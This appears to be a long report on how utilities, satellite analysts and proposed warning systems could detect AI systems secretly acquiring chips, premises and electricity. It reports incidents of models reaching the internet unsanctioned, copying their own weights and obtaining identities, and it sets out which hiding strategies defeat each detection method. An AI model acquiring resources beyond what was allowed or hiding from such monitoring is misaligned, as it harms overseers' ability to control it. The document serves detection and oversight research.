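Engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, tested for mines more directly by cutting off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 megawatts, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines. A mine cannot collect work or submit results without the internet. An AI model running on its own server would probably cause a less clear drop in load, because it could continue any task that didn't need the internet. Even with tests like this, finding a mine takes several weeks to several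 months, according to Russian press reports.

### The energy balance

A utility can find stolen power without knowing who is stealing it. It measures the power entering a line and subtracts everything it can account for:

unexplained load = power supplied − technical losses − metered use

Technical losses are the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat. If a line receives 10.0 megawatts, has technical losses of 0.5 and delivers 8.1 through customers' meters, the remaining 1.4 megawatts are going somewhere that the utility does not bill.

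The number of chips that the missing 1.4 megawatts could run depends on how much power each chip uses in practice. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but the server around it also has processors, memory and fans, and Parshall puts the total at about 1 kilowatt per chip under heavy use. Cooling adds 30 to 110 per cent. With Parshall's middle assumption of 60 per cent, each H100 accounts for 1.6 kilowatts, so the missing power could run 875 of them. With the most efficient cooling, it could run about 1,080. The same power could also run 420 mining machines or about 50 cannabis farms, and a utility can't tell from the balance alone which of these is using it.

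The method works for a gap this large, but a smaller gap could come from errors in the estimated losses. Researchers modelled networks using readings from 100 British smart meters and found that losses calculated from half-hourly data were 9 to 24 per cent too low. If the same error affected the 0.5 megawatts of losses in the example, it would create a false gap of 45 to 120 kilowatts, the load of 28 to 75 H100s. Eight H100s, enough to run a large open-weight model, would use about 13 kilowatts, which is too little to distinguish from that error. The utility can detect smaller loads by watching for a sudden change in the gap, since a constant error would not cause one. But equipment that was already running when the monitoring began may be mistaken for part of the losses.

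BC Hydro, the utility in the Canadian province of British Columbia, built a system like this to find cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s, roughly 1.6 per cent of its sales. The system compared readings from some 9,100 measuring points, about six on each main local line, with those from customers' smart meters, and BC Hydro sent crews to the places where the figures did not match. Theft fell by more than 80 per cent. The balance explains only part of that fall, because it did not cover the whole network until 2015, and theft had been falling since 2012 as BC Hydro installed smart meters and analysed their data. Each site's lamps used an estimated 20 to 32 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with cooling, which makes this case a better precedent for a small AI system than most of the mines.

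### Steady use day and night

The second sign is how demand varies over the day. Most businesses use much more electricity when they are open. Engineers measure this with the load factor, average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a machine that never stops has one close to 1.

A cryptocurrency mine uses electricity at a steady rate day and night, because an idle machine earns nothing. AI training also runs through the night, but its power draw falls during each training step while the chips exchange results. In one run that Parshall examined, the draw of 16 H100s swung between about 8.6 and 11 kilowatts every ten seconds. Commercial smart meters usually record 15-minute averages, which hide these swings and make training look as flat as mining. The electricity use of a server that answers requests depends on when the requests arrive. A public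 chatbot would probably be busiest during the day, while a model working for a single agent might be busy or idle at any hour. Answering requests is the kind of computing an independent agent would need most, so its electricity use may lack the flat pattern that exposes a mine.

Few ordinary buildings have a flat load, but estimates of how few vary widely. Parshall looked for buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. He found 6 among 796 with measured data, or 0.8 per cent, but almost none in a national computer model of commercial buildings. About 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. A utility screen would flag around 7,100 of them if the measured share applied to all, and around 14 if the modelled share did. The measured buildings are a convenience sample and the model may leave out unusual buildings, so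 the true number could be anywhere between the two.

Flagging buildings sooner produces more false alarms. The 0.8 per cent figure comes from a year of readings. When Parshall counted buildings with flat readings in at least one month, the measured number rose from 6 to 32. A new tenant with one flat month on record could belong to this larger group.

### A test on real meter data

Parshall also tested how well load data would reveal a hidden group of 16 H100s. He had no real cases, so he added the power such a group would use to recordings from real buildings and checked whether simple rules detected it. He says an AI wrote the appendices that report these tests, so the details deserve some caution.

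The slower test used 804 meters at 14 sites, mostly campuses. The rule flagged any meter whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20 per cent and stayed up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of the hidden groups of chips when the customer's own use was one to five times that of the chips. When Parshall ran it with no chips added, it flagged 17 of the 804 meters, or about 2 per cent.

At the same rate of about two per cent, the rule would produce roughly 26,000 false alarms among the 1.22 million or so US business accounts that use at least as much power as 16 H100s. If ten of those accounts held a hidden AI system (an invented number) and the rule caught eight of them, about one alarm in 3,200 would be genuine. Also requiring the load to become flatter cut the 17 false alarms to 4, but the stricter rule missed about half or more of the hidden groups that the first had caught. Neither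 rule can raise an alarm until the chips have been running for six months, by which time an agent could have earned or stolen enough to move elsewhere.

The faster tests used one-second readings from three meters on the campus of the California Institute of Technology. A power line has three live wires, and the results depended on whether the chips drew from one of them or evenly from all three, as well as on what Parshall looked for and where:

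- **The chips switching on.** At the meter of a single large building, the detector found 98 to 100 per cent of these jumps, with between one false alarm every two weeks and five. At the meter for the campus's main supply, it did no better than chance when the chips drew evenly from all three wires, because ordinary changes in the campus's use were too large. When they drew from only one, a more sensitive setting found every jump in the winter and summer recordings but none in March.
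- **The ten-second swings of training.** When the chips drew from only one wire, the detector found the swings in every hour at the two smaller meters. When they drew evenly from all three, it mostly lost them. False alarms usually came close to the target of one a day, but a few combinations of meter and season produced 7 to 13 times as many.

These faster methods need data that utilities do not usually collect from their customers. According to Parshall, most of the smart meters now installed record a reading once a minute at best. Even with that data, one false alarm a day on each of the country's 200,000 main local lines would add up to about six million a month. The test for training swings would also miss any independent agent that only runs a finished model, since such an agent would never produce those swings.

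### Customers who pay the bill

The energy balance detects only power that nobody is billed for. If the user of the missing 1.4 megawatts in the example opened an account, metered use would rise to 9.5 megawatts and the gap would close, even though the same machines were still running.

Miners steal electricity because it is their main running cost, but an AI system has much less reason to. Eight H100s would use about 9,300 kilowatt-hours a month with cooling, which would cost roughly $1,200 at an assumed 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same eight chips on Akash would cost nearly $16,000 a month. Stealing the power would therefore save little, and theft is the sign that utilities are best at detecting.

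Utilities sometimes pursue customers who pay. Chelan County in Washington State, where electricity is cheap, had found 28 unauthorised mines by March 2018 and shut down 19. Most of the operators were paying for their electricity but running heavy equipment on connections that the utility had not approved for it. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes that used a lot of power, so that they could look for cannabis. According to filings in a lawsuit over the practice, the threshold for listing a home fell to an average of about 3.8 kilowatts. An average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts, and two H100s with cooling would add 3.2, which would put it just over the threshold. A large house with electric heating could also exceed it.

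Each of these utilities had its own reason to look, such as an overloaded transformer or a customer on the wrong rate. A business that pays the commercial rate for power its connection can handle gives the utility no such reason. Parshall concludes that a utility would find such a business only if a regulator required it to search.

### What a large customer has to disclose

A utility learns most about a customer before it switches on the power. Someone who wants a very large connection has to apply years ahead, and the utility studies whether its lines can carry the load.

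Texas has some of the most detailed rules. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new customers that want 75 megawatts or more at one site. They must show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, describe their backup generators and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state. This disclosure is meant to stop developers from reserving power in several places for one project. It could also expose a buyer who approaches several utilities at once, if the applications use the same name.

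In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard connection rules for loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the high-voltage network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, is working on how utilities should study large computing loads. It is concerned that a data centre can drop off the grid within seconds and destabilise it. For these studies, utilities collect technical information about how the equipment behaves electrically, which would not reveal who controls the company.

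The table converts these thresholds into H100s at 1.6 kilowatts each.

| H100s | Load with cooling | What a US utility would probably have on file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 kW | A household or small office account |
| 16 | 26 kW | A business account, one of about 1.22 million that size or larger |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | A business account and perhaps a study of the local line |
| 12,500 | 20 MW | A detailed study, and standard federal rules if the 2025 proposal takes effect |
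| 47,000 | 75 MW | The disclosures that Texas requires |

The servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 in the Super Micro case would use about 23 megawatts with cooling, based on the earlier estimate of 14,500 chips. Even a purchase that large would be well below the Texas threshold.

Below these thresholds, a business customer usually gives a name, an address, a way to pay and an estimate of the power it needs. Mona, the AI agent running the Stockholm café, arranged an electricity contract on those terms. A tenant who moves into an old workshop that already has a large enough electricity supply may not need to apply for a new connection. If an agent rents rack space in a commercial data centre, the utility has no dealings with the agent, because the data centre is the customer.

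### On-site generation

A company can avoid the utility by generating its own power, but this leaves other evidence. A generator needs fuel deliveries or a gas connection, and satellites can detect the heat from large gas turbines. Solar power needs a lot of space. Running 16 H100s around the clock takes about 620 kilowatt-hours a day, so with five hours of full sun a day, the owner would need about 125 kilowatts of panels, plus batteries for the night.

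Chips could also be hidden inside a factory that already generates its own electricity. Parshall examined the largest version of this, 20,000 H100s using 32 megawatts. Only about fifty US industrial sites use enough power to absorb that much without an obvious change, and they already report their output and fuel use to the government in detail. He leaves off-grid generation for future work, so there is no comparable estimate for a small system with its own generator.

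### Many small sites

The Malaysian miners spread their machines over thousands of premises, and a developer could do the same with AI training. Parshall asks how many inspections it would take to catch such a developer. He assumes an international agreement that requires owners to register large groups of chips and allows inspectors to enter any business.

In his example, a developer trains a large model (10²⁶ operations) over two years on 131 groups of 16 chips, each behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power. About 235,000 US sites are big enough. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen fraction *f* of them and always recognise the chips when they see them, the chance of missing all 131 groups is

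(1 − *f*)¹³¹

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the chance of finding none has to fall to 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 2.3 per cent, or about 5,300 visits over two years (2,650 a year). This is manageable, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. If inspectors recognised the chips only half the time, they would need twice as many visits.

The result depends on the developer needing many sites. An independent agent that just runs a finished model needs only one. To have the same chance of finding that site, the inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the 235,000, or about 112,000 a year. They would be more likely to find at least one copy of the agent if it ran copies at several sites, but finding one would not necessarily lead them to the rest.

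More sites also mean more people who might reveal them. Parshall estimates that each group of 16 chips needs hands-on repair by a technician about once a year, so a developer with 131 groups would have to employ at least one or two people full time for repairs alone, plus electricians and building staff who might notice an unusual installation. An agent with one group would need only about one repair visit a year.

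## Finding data centres from satellite images and public records

Anyone can buy satellite images, so an outsider can look for large data centres without seeing a utility's meter readings. The nonprofit institute Epoch AI does this for its public database of AI data centres, and its estimates of a site's power capacity are usually right to within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI has more trouble finding small sites, and satellite images cannot show who controls a building.

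### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

The search usually begins with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and Epoch's earlier research as starting points. The researchers use these to narrow the search to a city or county, then examine satellite images of it. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of newly cleared land there and matched the buildings to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Researchers using this method would probably miss a site that nobody had written about, unless it was near a known one. Epoch's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

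Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, which looks like boxes with fans on top; a row of backup generators alongside; and a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to date land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

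The cooling equipment is the basis for the power estimate, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The researchers then calculate

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

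IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

The model can give a badly wrong estimate if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they applied the cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

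Permits provide a separate check, because data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The application may include the number of generators, the address, the owner and blueprints. Epoch AI had six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

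### How Epoch AI arrived at 946 megawatts for Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. In September 2026 it was the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces its growth through dated images:

- On 28 February 2025, contractors were clearing land next to an existing building.
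- By 8 September there were 121 air-cooled chillers on the site, enough for about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. Gas turbines stood at a plant across the state line in Mississippi, not yet fully connected.
- By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI believes the first group of chips was running.
- By 15 June 2026 there was enough cooling for about 850 megawatts and enough generating equipment for about 900.

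The 946 figure itself is not based on counting fans. In a filing for its share offering, SpaceX gave the "compute power" of three stages of the site as about 210, 220 and more than 400 megawatts. Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers that hold the AI chips. Its standard allowance for the rest of the computing equipment is 14 per cent, which gives

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 ≈ 946 megawatts

Estimates from the images agree well with the company's numbers. The cooling estimate is 10 per cent lower and the generator estimate is 5 per cent lower. A secret site would have no share filing to compare against, so an analyst would have to rely only on the equipment visible in the images.

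According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. By November, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use had overtaken it at 1,037 megawatts, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the remainder is probably not concealed, because the database concentrates on sites of about 100 megawatts or more that opened in 2024 or later, and many smaller ones are hard to find. Some large buildings are also difficult to measure. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of the company's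 own AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, which ordinary photographs usually can't. The best-known example is from Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which is in a former factory. When the local chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June 2024, the mayor and the utilities already knew about it, but city council members told NPR (2024) that they had found out that day or the night before.

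The grid could not at first supply all the power the site needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines. At least 16 were in place by 12 June, with a total capacity of 105 megawatts, according to Congressman Frank Pallone's letter to Musk (Pallone, 2026). Residents noticed the turbines, and on 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group that brings environmental lawsuits, asked the county health department for any permits. The department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

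The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that the group had the site photographed from the air on 9 April 2025 and counted 35 turbines. Mayor Paul Young, who said he had been in touch with xAI, replied, "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on." The group then took thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA: xAI allegedly pollutes Memphis with over 30 methane gas turbines*. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, so one set of images can't prove that all 33 were running at once. But recent shutdowns would hardly explain the heat from the 18 turbines beyond the mayor's 15 if xAI had been keeping them in storage.

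The two sides also disagreed about the law. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without a permit. According to Fortune (2025), a lawyer for the environmental group said that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), which gave the company's side, reported that the site had begun receiving 150 megawatts from the grid on 1 May. It added that xAI was removing the temporary turbines, although about half of those in operation would stay until a second substation was ready.

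On 2 July the health department granted the permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) points out that a satellite image from the previous day showed at least 24 on the site. xAI later removed the ones without a permit. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a new rule that even portable or temporary turbines need permits.

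By then the dispute had moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI subsidiary had bought a former power plant to supply Colossus 2. The environmental group says the first public sign of turbines running there was a series of noise complaints from neighbours in November 2025. But Epoch AI's image from 8 September, about two months before the complaints, showed turbines at the plant.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and its subsidiary had installed 27 turbines without permits, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. xAI's defence was that Mississippi's regulator had told it in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In March 2026 the regulator approved a permit for 41 turbines. On 30 October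 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". The court has not yet decided the case.

Residents and the environmental group needed about two months to establish that the turbines in Memphis had no permits, and more than ten months to show how many were running. Comparing photographs with a permit database is cheap and doesn't require the owner's cooperation. However, the turbines there in June 2024 averaged 6.6 megawatts each, enough for about 4,000 H100 accelerators with cooling, so an AI system with a few servers would not need one.

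### Secrecy is normal in this business

People in Memphis knew that xAI was behind the turbines. A hidden buyer might be more secretive, but secrecy would not necessarily distinguish it from ordinary developers, who often buy land through newly formed companies, give projects code names and ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

xAI's own purchases are an example. Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in a directory of data centres, reports that an affiliate called CTC Properties acquired the Colossus 2 site, which comprised a warehouse and two neighbouring plots. The Southaven plant went to MZX Tech, which NAACP (2026) identifies in its complaint as a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI. On the deeds alone, two companies with unfamiliar names had bought a warehouse and an old power plant.

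*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that 20 residents of Mason County, Kentucky, received offers for their land. It also reports that five elected officials in different counties said non-disclosure agreements prevented them from sharing information with their constituents. Six large developers, including Amazon, Google and xAI, declined to discuss their use of such agreements or did not respond.

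An AI system that bought land through a shell company could leave the same records, so an investigator would also need to find out other facts, probably starting with whether anyone has met the buyer, which is likely the most useful. In Memphis, the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities all knew who the buyer was and could have confirmed it to a regulator in confidence. If the lawyer, land agent and builder had all taken instructions by email from someone they had never met, that would be much more unusual than a non-disclosure agreement.

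It would also help to know whether an established parent company acknowledges the buyer and whether the secrecy ends at the usual stage of the project. The Memphis chamber announced xAI's second site on 7 March 2025, a week after land clearing began. A developer usually has to come forward at about this stage because it needs permits, workers and often a tax agreement. An owner still unknown after the chips started running would therefore be a better reason to investigate than one unknown when the land was sold. A human criminal or a sanctioned company might also fail all these tests, so the tests could identify a concealed buyer without showing that it was an AI.

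### Could a data centre stay hidden from a government?

Researchers have studied how to find data centres because a treaty limiting AI development would be hard to enforce if countries could build them in secret. They have governments and companies in mind, but a data centre owned by an AI system would give off the same heat.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a facility shrinks. The table combines its findings with Epoch AI's estimate that a large data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. The costs for the smaller sites are rough because the estimate is based on much larger ones.

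| H100s or equivalent | IT power | Approximate cost | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $380 million | Large cooling towers or chillers beside a fairly small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $38 million | Chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3.8 million | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Very low |

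Cooling explains why data centres below about 10 megawatts are harder to detect. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Just 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but the US has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so that is still more than 150,000 buildings. An analyst would have to pick out the few with large towers at ground level.

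Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. They acknowledge that a single study can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if its owner actively hides it.

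Governments have other methods, but each has a similar weakness:

- In the US, a search of power records would also flag smelters, paper mills and 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.
- Sales records help to trace chips. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the rest are traceable too, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.
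- Suppliers of specialised parts may know of a site that nobody has declared, as Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They also propose inspections of suspicious buildings.
- People talk. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), note that a data centre involves hardware vendors, cooling technicians and many others, any of whom could report it. They also want to monitor the chip repair trade. A small site involves fewer people.

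As chips become more efficient, data centres become harder to find from satellite images and public records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 megawatts today would take less than 1 megawatt in five years, and the building housing it would look like a supermarket from above.

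#### Where a data centre could hide

The easiest hiding place is an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares several options for hiding 100,000 H100s. Underwater sites are feasible but very hard to maintain, because large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair. Underground sites, such as old mines, are much easier to maintain, and the owner could pass off the construction as mining. Scher and Thiergart point out that sensors that detect underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. An industrial building needs little construction, and equipment deliveries and staff arriving for work would not stand out.

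Colossus 1 shows how quickly a company can convert a factory into a data centre. It was conspicuous only because its size required dozens of turbines, and a conversion for 100 H100s would not need any.

An owner could also divide the chips among many small sites, as the Malaysian miners did with their machines. A hundred containers with 100 H100s each would match a 10-megawatt data centre. None would have distinctive cooling, but the owner would leave a hundred sets of leases and utility accounts.

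Satellite images do not show when a new tenant rents space in a shared data centre, because the building is already there and its cooling fans are already running. In this arrangement, called colocation, several companies rent racks in one facility and share its power and cooling. According to Lawfare, colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a data centre even after a complete analysis, because AI companies keep many of their rental deals secret. The operator of a shared facility is better placed to notice an unusual tenant than an analyst studying satellite images.

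### How much warning construction gives

A new data centre takes long enough to build that outsiders can find it before it starts operating. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks took between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation. The land purchase comes even earlier. But part of a site can start operating much sooner, and xAI has been unusually fast.

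| Way of getting computing power | First sign an outsider could see | Time until the chips ran |
|---|---|---|
| Large new data centre | Start of construction | About 1 to 3.6 years |
| Colossus 2, first group of chips | Land clearing in February 2025 | Under 8 months |
| Colossus 1, in a former factory | Arrival of the first generators | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's lease at Colossus 2 | News of the lease in May 2026 | About a month |
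| One server from a cloud provider | None | Minutes |

The Colossus 1 figure comes from Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, and the lease date from Data Center Map.

The useful warning is shorter than these times suggest, because early construction looks similar whatever the building is for. Cleared land beside a Memphis warehouse could have meant another warehouse. The 121 chillers were much better evidence, but the image that showed them was taken only 41 days before the first chips were apparently running. The chillers may have arrived earlier, since high-resolution images of a site can be months apart.

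On these figures, an AI system that bought land and built a large data centre would probably give outsiders at least several months' warning, and more likely one to four years. It would also need hundreds of millions of dollars before the building was noticeable from the air. If it rented a server instead, it could be running the same day, and satellite images would show no change.

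## Two proposals for a shared warning system

A bank, a cloud provider and an electricity utility might each hold one record of the same acquisition and see nothing odd in it. In 2026, two groups published plans for combining such evidence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), proposed a list of indicators and a scale of warning levels. Bollinger and colleagues, in an Arcadia Impact project, proposed an independent body that would collect evidence visible to outsiders.

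### IST's indicators

The IST proposal adapts a method called "indications and warning", which American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War. They listed in advance the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and then looked for evidence of each. Analysts used the list to decide what information to collect, and officials used it to plan responses before they needed them. The distinction between an indicator (a sign to watch for) and an indication (a documented instance of it) comes from this method.

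Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators of lost control:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow the developer's.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
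- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining outside resources beyond what the operators allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour after release.

Their version of resource acquisition is broader than infrastructure acquisition, because it includes temporary gains and extra permissions on a computer. It is also more digital. The signs they suggest are odd requests to other software, unusual requests for permissions, unexpected network connections, and data leaving the system. An employer or a cloud provider might see these, but a bank, a company registry or a utility would not.

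The report describes eleven kinds of behaviour that researchers or users have already observed, but it classifies none of them as unauthorised resource acquisition. At least two would fit that category. GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA during a test, and several models in another experiment copied what appeared to be their own weights to an outside server.

### Which warning level applies?

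IST's scale runs from 0 to 5 and borrows from Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
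| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; incidents becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

In February, the report took no position on the current level. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 to three sets of incidents, all involving unauthorised resource acquisition. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face.

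The second came from Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its models had reached the internet. In those runs, the models gained access to the production systems of three organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to publish a software package as part of a hacking exercise. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number, found a free email provider instead, and then published the package. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people unconnected with the test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, so this is weak evidence about what the model would do if it knew it was on the real internet. But it is a rare record of an agent trying to obtain both an identity and money outside a simulation.

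The third set came from the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests. The most serious was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to get malicious code into an open-source project under invented identities. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code.

A careful reader could agree with Level 2 because the incidents were few, they all began in tests, and some safeguards were switched off. The same evidence could also support Level 3, because several incidents at two developers had a similar pattern. IST also finds two indicators in the Hugging Face case, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, which meets another condition for Level 3.

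The UK case could also be placed at Level 4. IST finds three indicators in it: resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. But the table separates the conditions with semicolons and does not make clear whether a case must meet all of them or only one. The UK case reaches Level 4 if one is enough, but not if all are necessary, since nobody has shown that such incidents are widespread.

The level also depends on what the reader is assessing. For resource acquisition alone, the conditions about combining indicators no longer apply, which leaves a choice between Levels 2 and 3. For chips, premises and electricity, the level would be 0, because nobody has published a case of an AI system acquiring them without authorisation. A single public number would hide this difference. IST could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing a separate level for each indicator and defining "isolated" and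 "widespread" with numbers. It would also need to specify a response for each level, which the scale does not yet do.

### Arcadia's twelve traces

Bollinger and colleagues started from the evidence available to outsiders. Over twelve weeks they interviewed 14 practitioners, including security engineers, AI safety researchers and investigators who use public sources to track weapons programmes. They then rated the feasibility and value of twelve traces that the escaped agent and the overreaching authorised system in their threat models might leave. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect a trace, and value is how much it would reveal. The ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates.

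| Feasibility | Value | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Published transcripts of AI systems disobeying or manipulating users; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires |
| Medium | High | Traffic to companies that run advanced models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing |
| Low, but high with regulatory access | High | Unexpected outside connections or copies |
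| High | Medium | Procurement records and regulatory filings; public code and leaked passwords; databases of AI incidents |
| Medium | Medium | Software vendors' security records; habits in how agents set up websites and servers; strange chains of decisions |
| Medium | Low | Activity at a pace no human could keep up |

The first trace already has a working example. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted online and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-like behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The method depends on a user noticing something and publishing it, and an agent running secretly on its own server has no user to do that.

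Procurement records are easy to obtain because governments publish many of their contracts and companies file accounts. Decades of records provide a baseline, so an analyst could notice if a ministry began concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers after installing an AI system. But a new manager or a price rise could cause the same change. The records show what the institution bought, but only insiders can answer the decisive question of whether the AI system departed from what its managers wanted. The records would also be of little use for detecting an agent that bought two servers through a private company, since such a company does not publish its orders.

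Unexpected copies would be much stronger evidence, because there are few harmless explanations for an AI model installing itself on a server that nobody ordered. Some public data could help find them, such as records of which internet addresses a domain name points to and logs of the certificates that secure websites, but a copy that runs no website might not appear in either. Cloud providers' logs and bills are more informative, so the rating rises from low to high if a regulator can demand them.

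### Watching the traffic to model providers

Bollinger and colleagues particularly emphasize monitoring the traffic between agents and the companies that run advanced models. One of their interviewees, a cybersecurity director, called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

The argument is that an agent needs a capable model for every step of its reasoning. The director estimated that an advanced model takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs to run, and some designs take 72 or more. Few companies operate such equipment at scale, so an agent without its own chips has to send requests to one of them, at publicly known internet addresses. It can't reason without these requests, even if it disguises its name and working hours. The agent should depend more on these companies as models improve by reasoning for longer.

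An observer on the network would see the address and the amount of traffic, but not the encrypted contents. Millions of ordinary programs send similar requests, so only an unusual volume or timing would stand out. It is also unclear who the observer would be. A company can see what leaves its own network and an internet provider can see what leaves a customer's, but an independent researcher normally sees neither, although the paper's summary suggests that outsiders could watch this traffic without privileged access. In Britain, internet providers must already keep a year of records. As a modest first step, the paper suggests that officials there could check whether the law allows anonymous, aggregate analysis of that traffic.

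Locally run models weaken the case further, because an agent with its own copy of a model sends no requests to a provider. One interviewee dismissed this possibility, saying that models on computers costing less than $5,000 are "really not that smart". But an agent could rent better hardware. In Palisade's experiment, the small Qwen model that copied itself from country to country needed only one older accelerator. If an agent rented accelerators, the companies renting them out would be better able to notice it than the companies that sell access to models.

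### What the summer of 2026 changed

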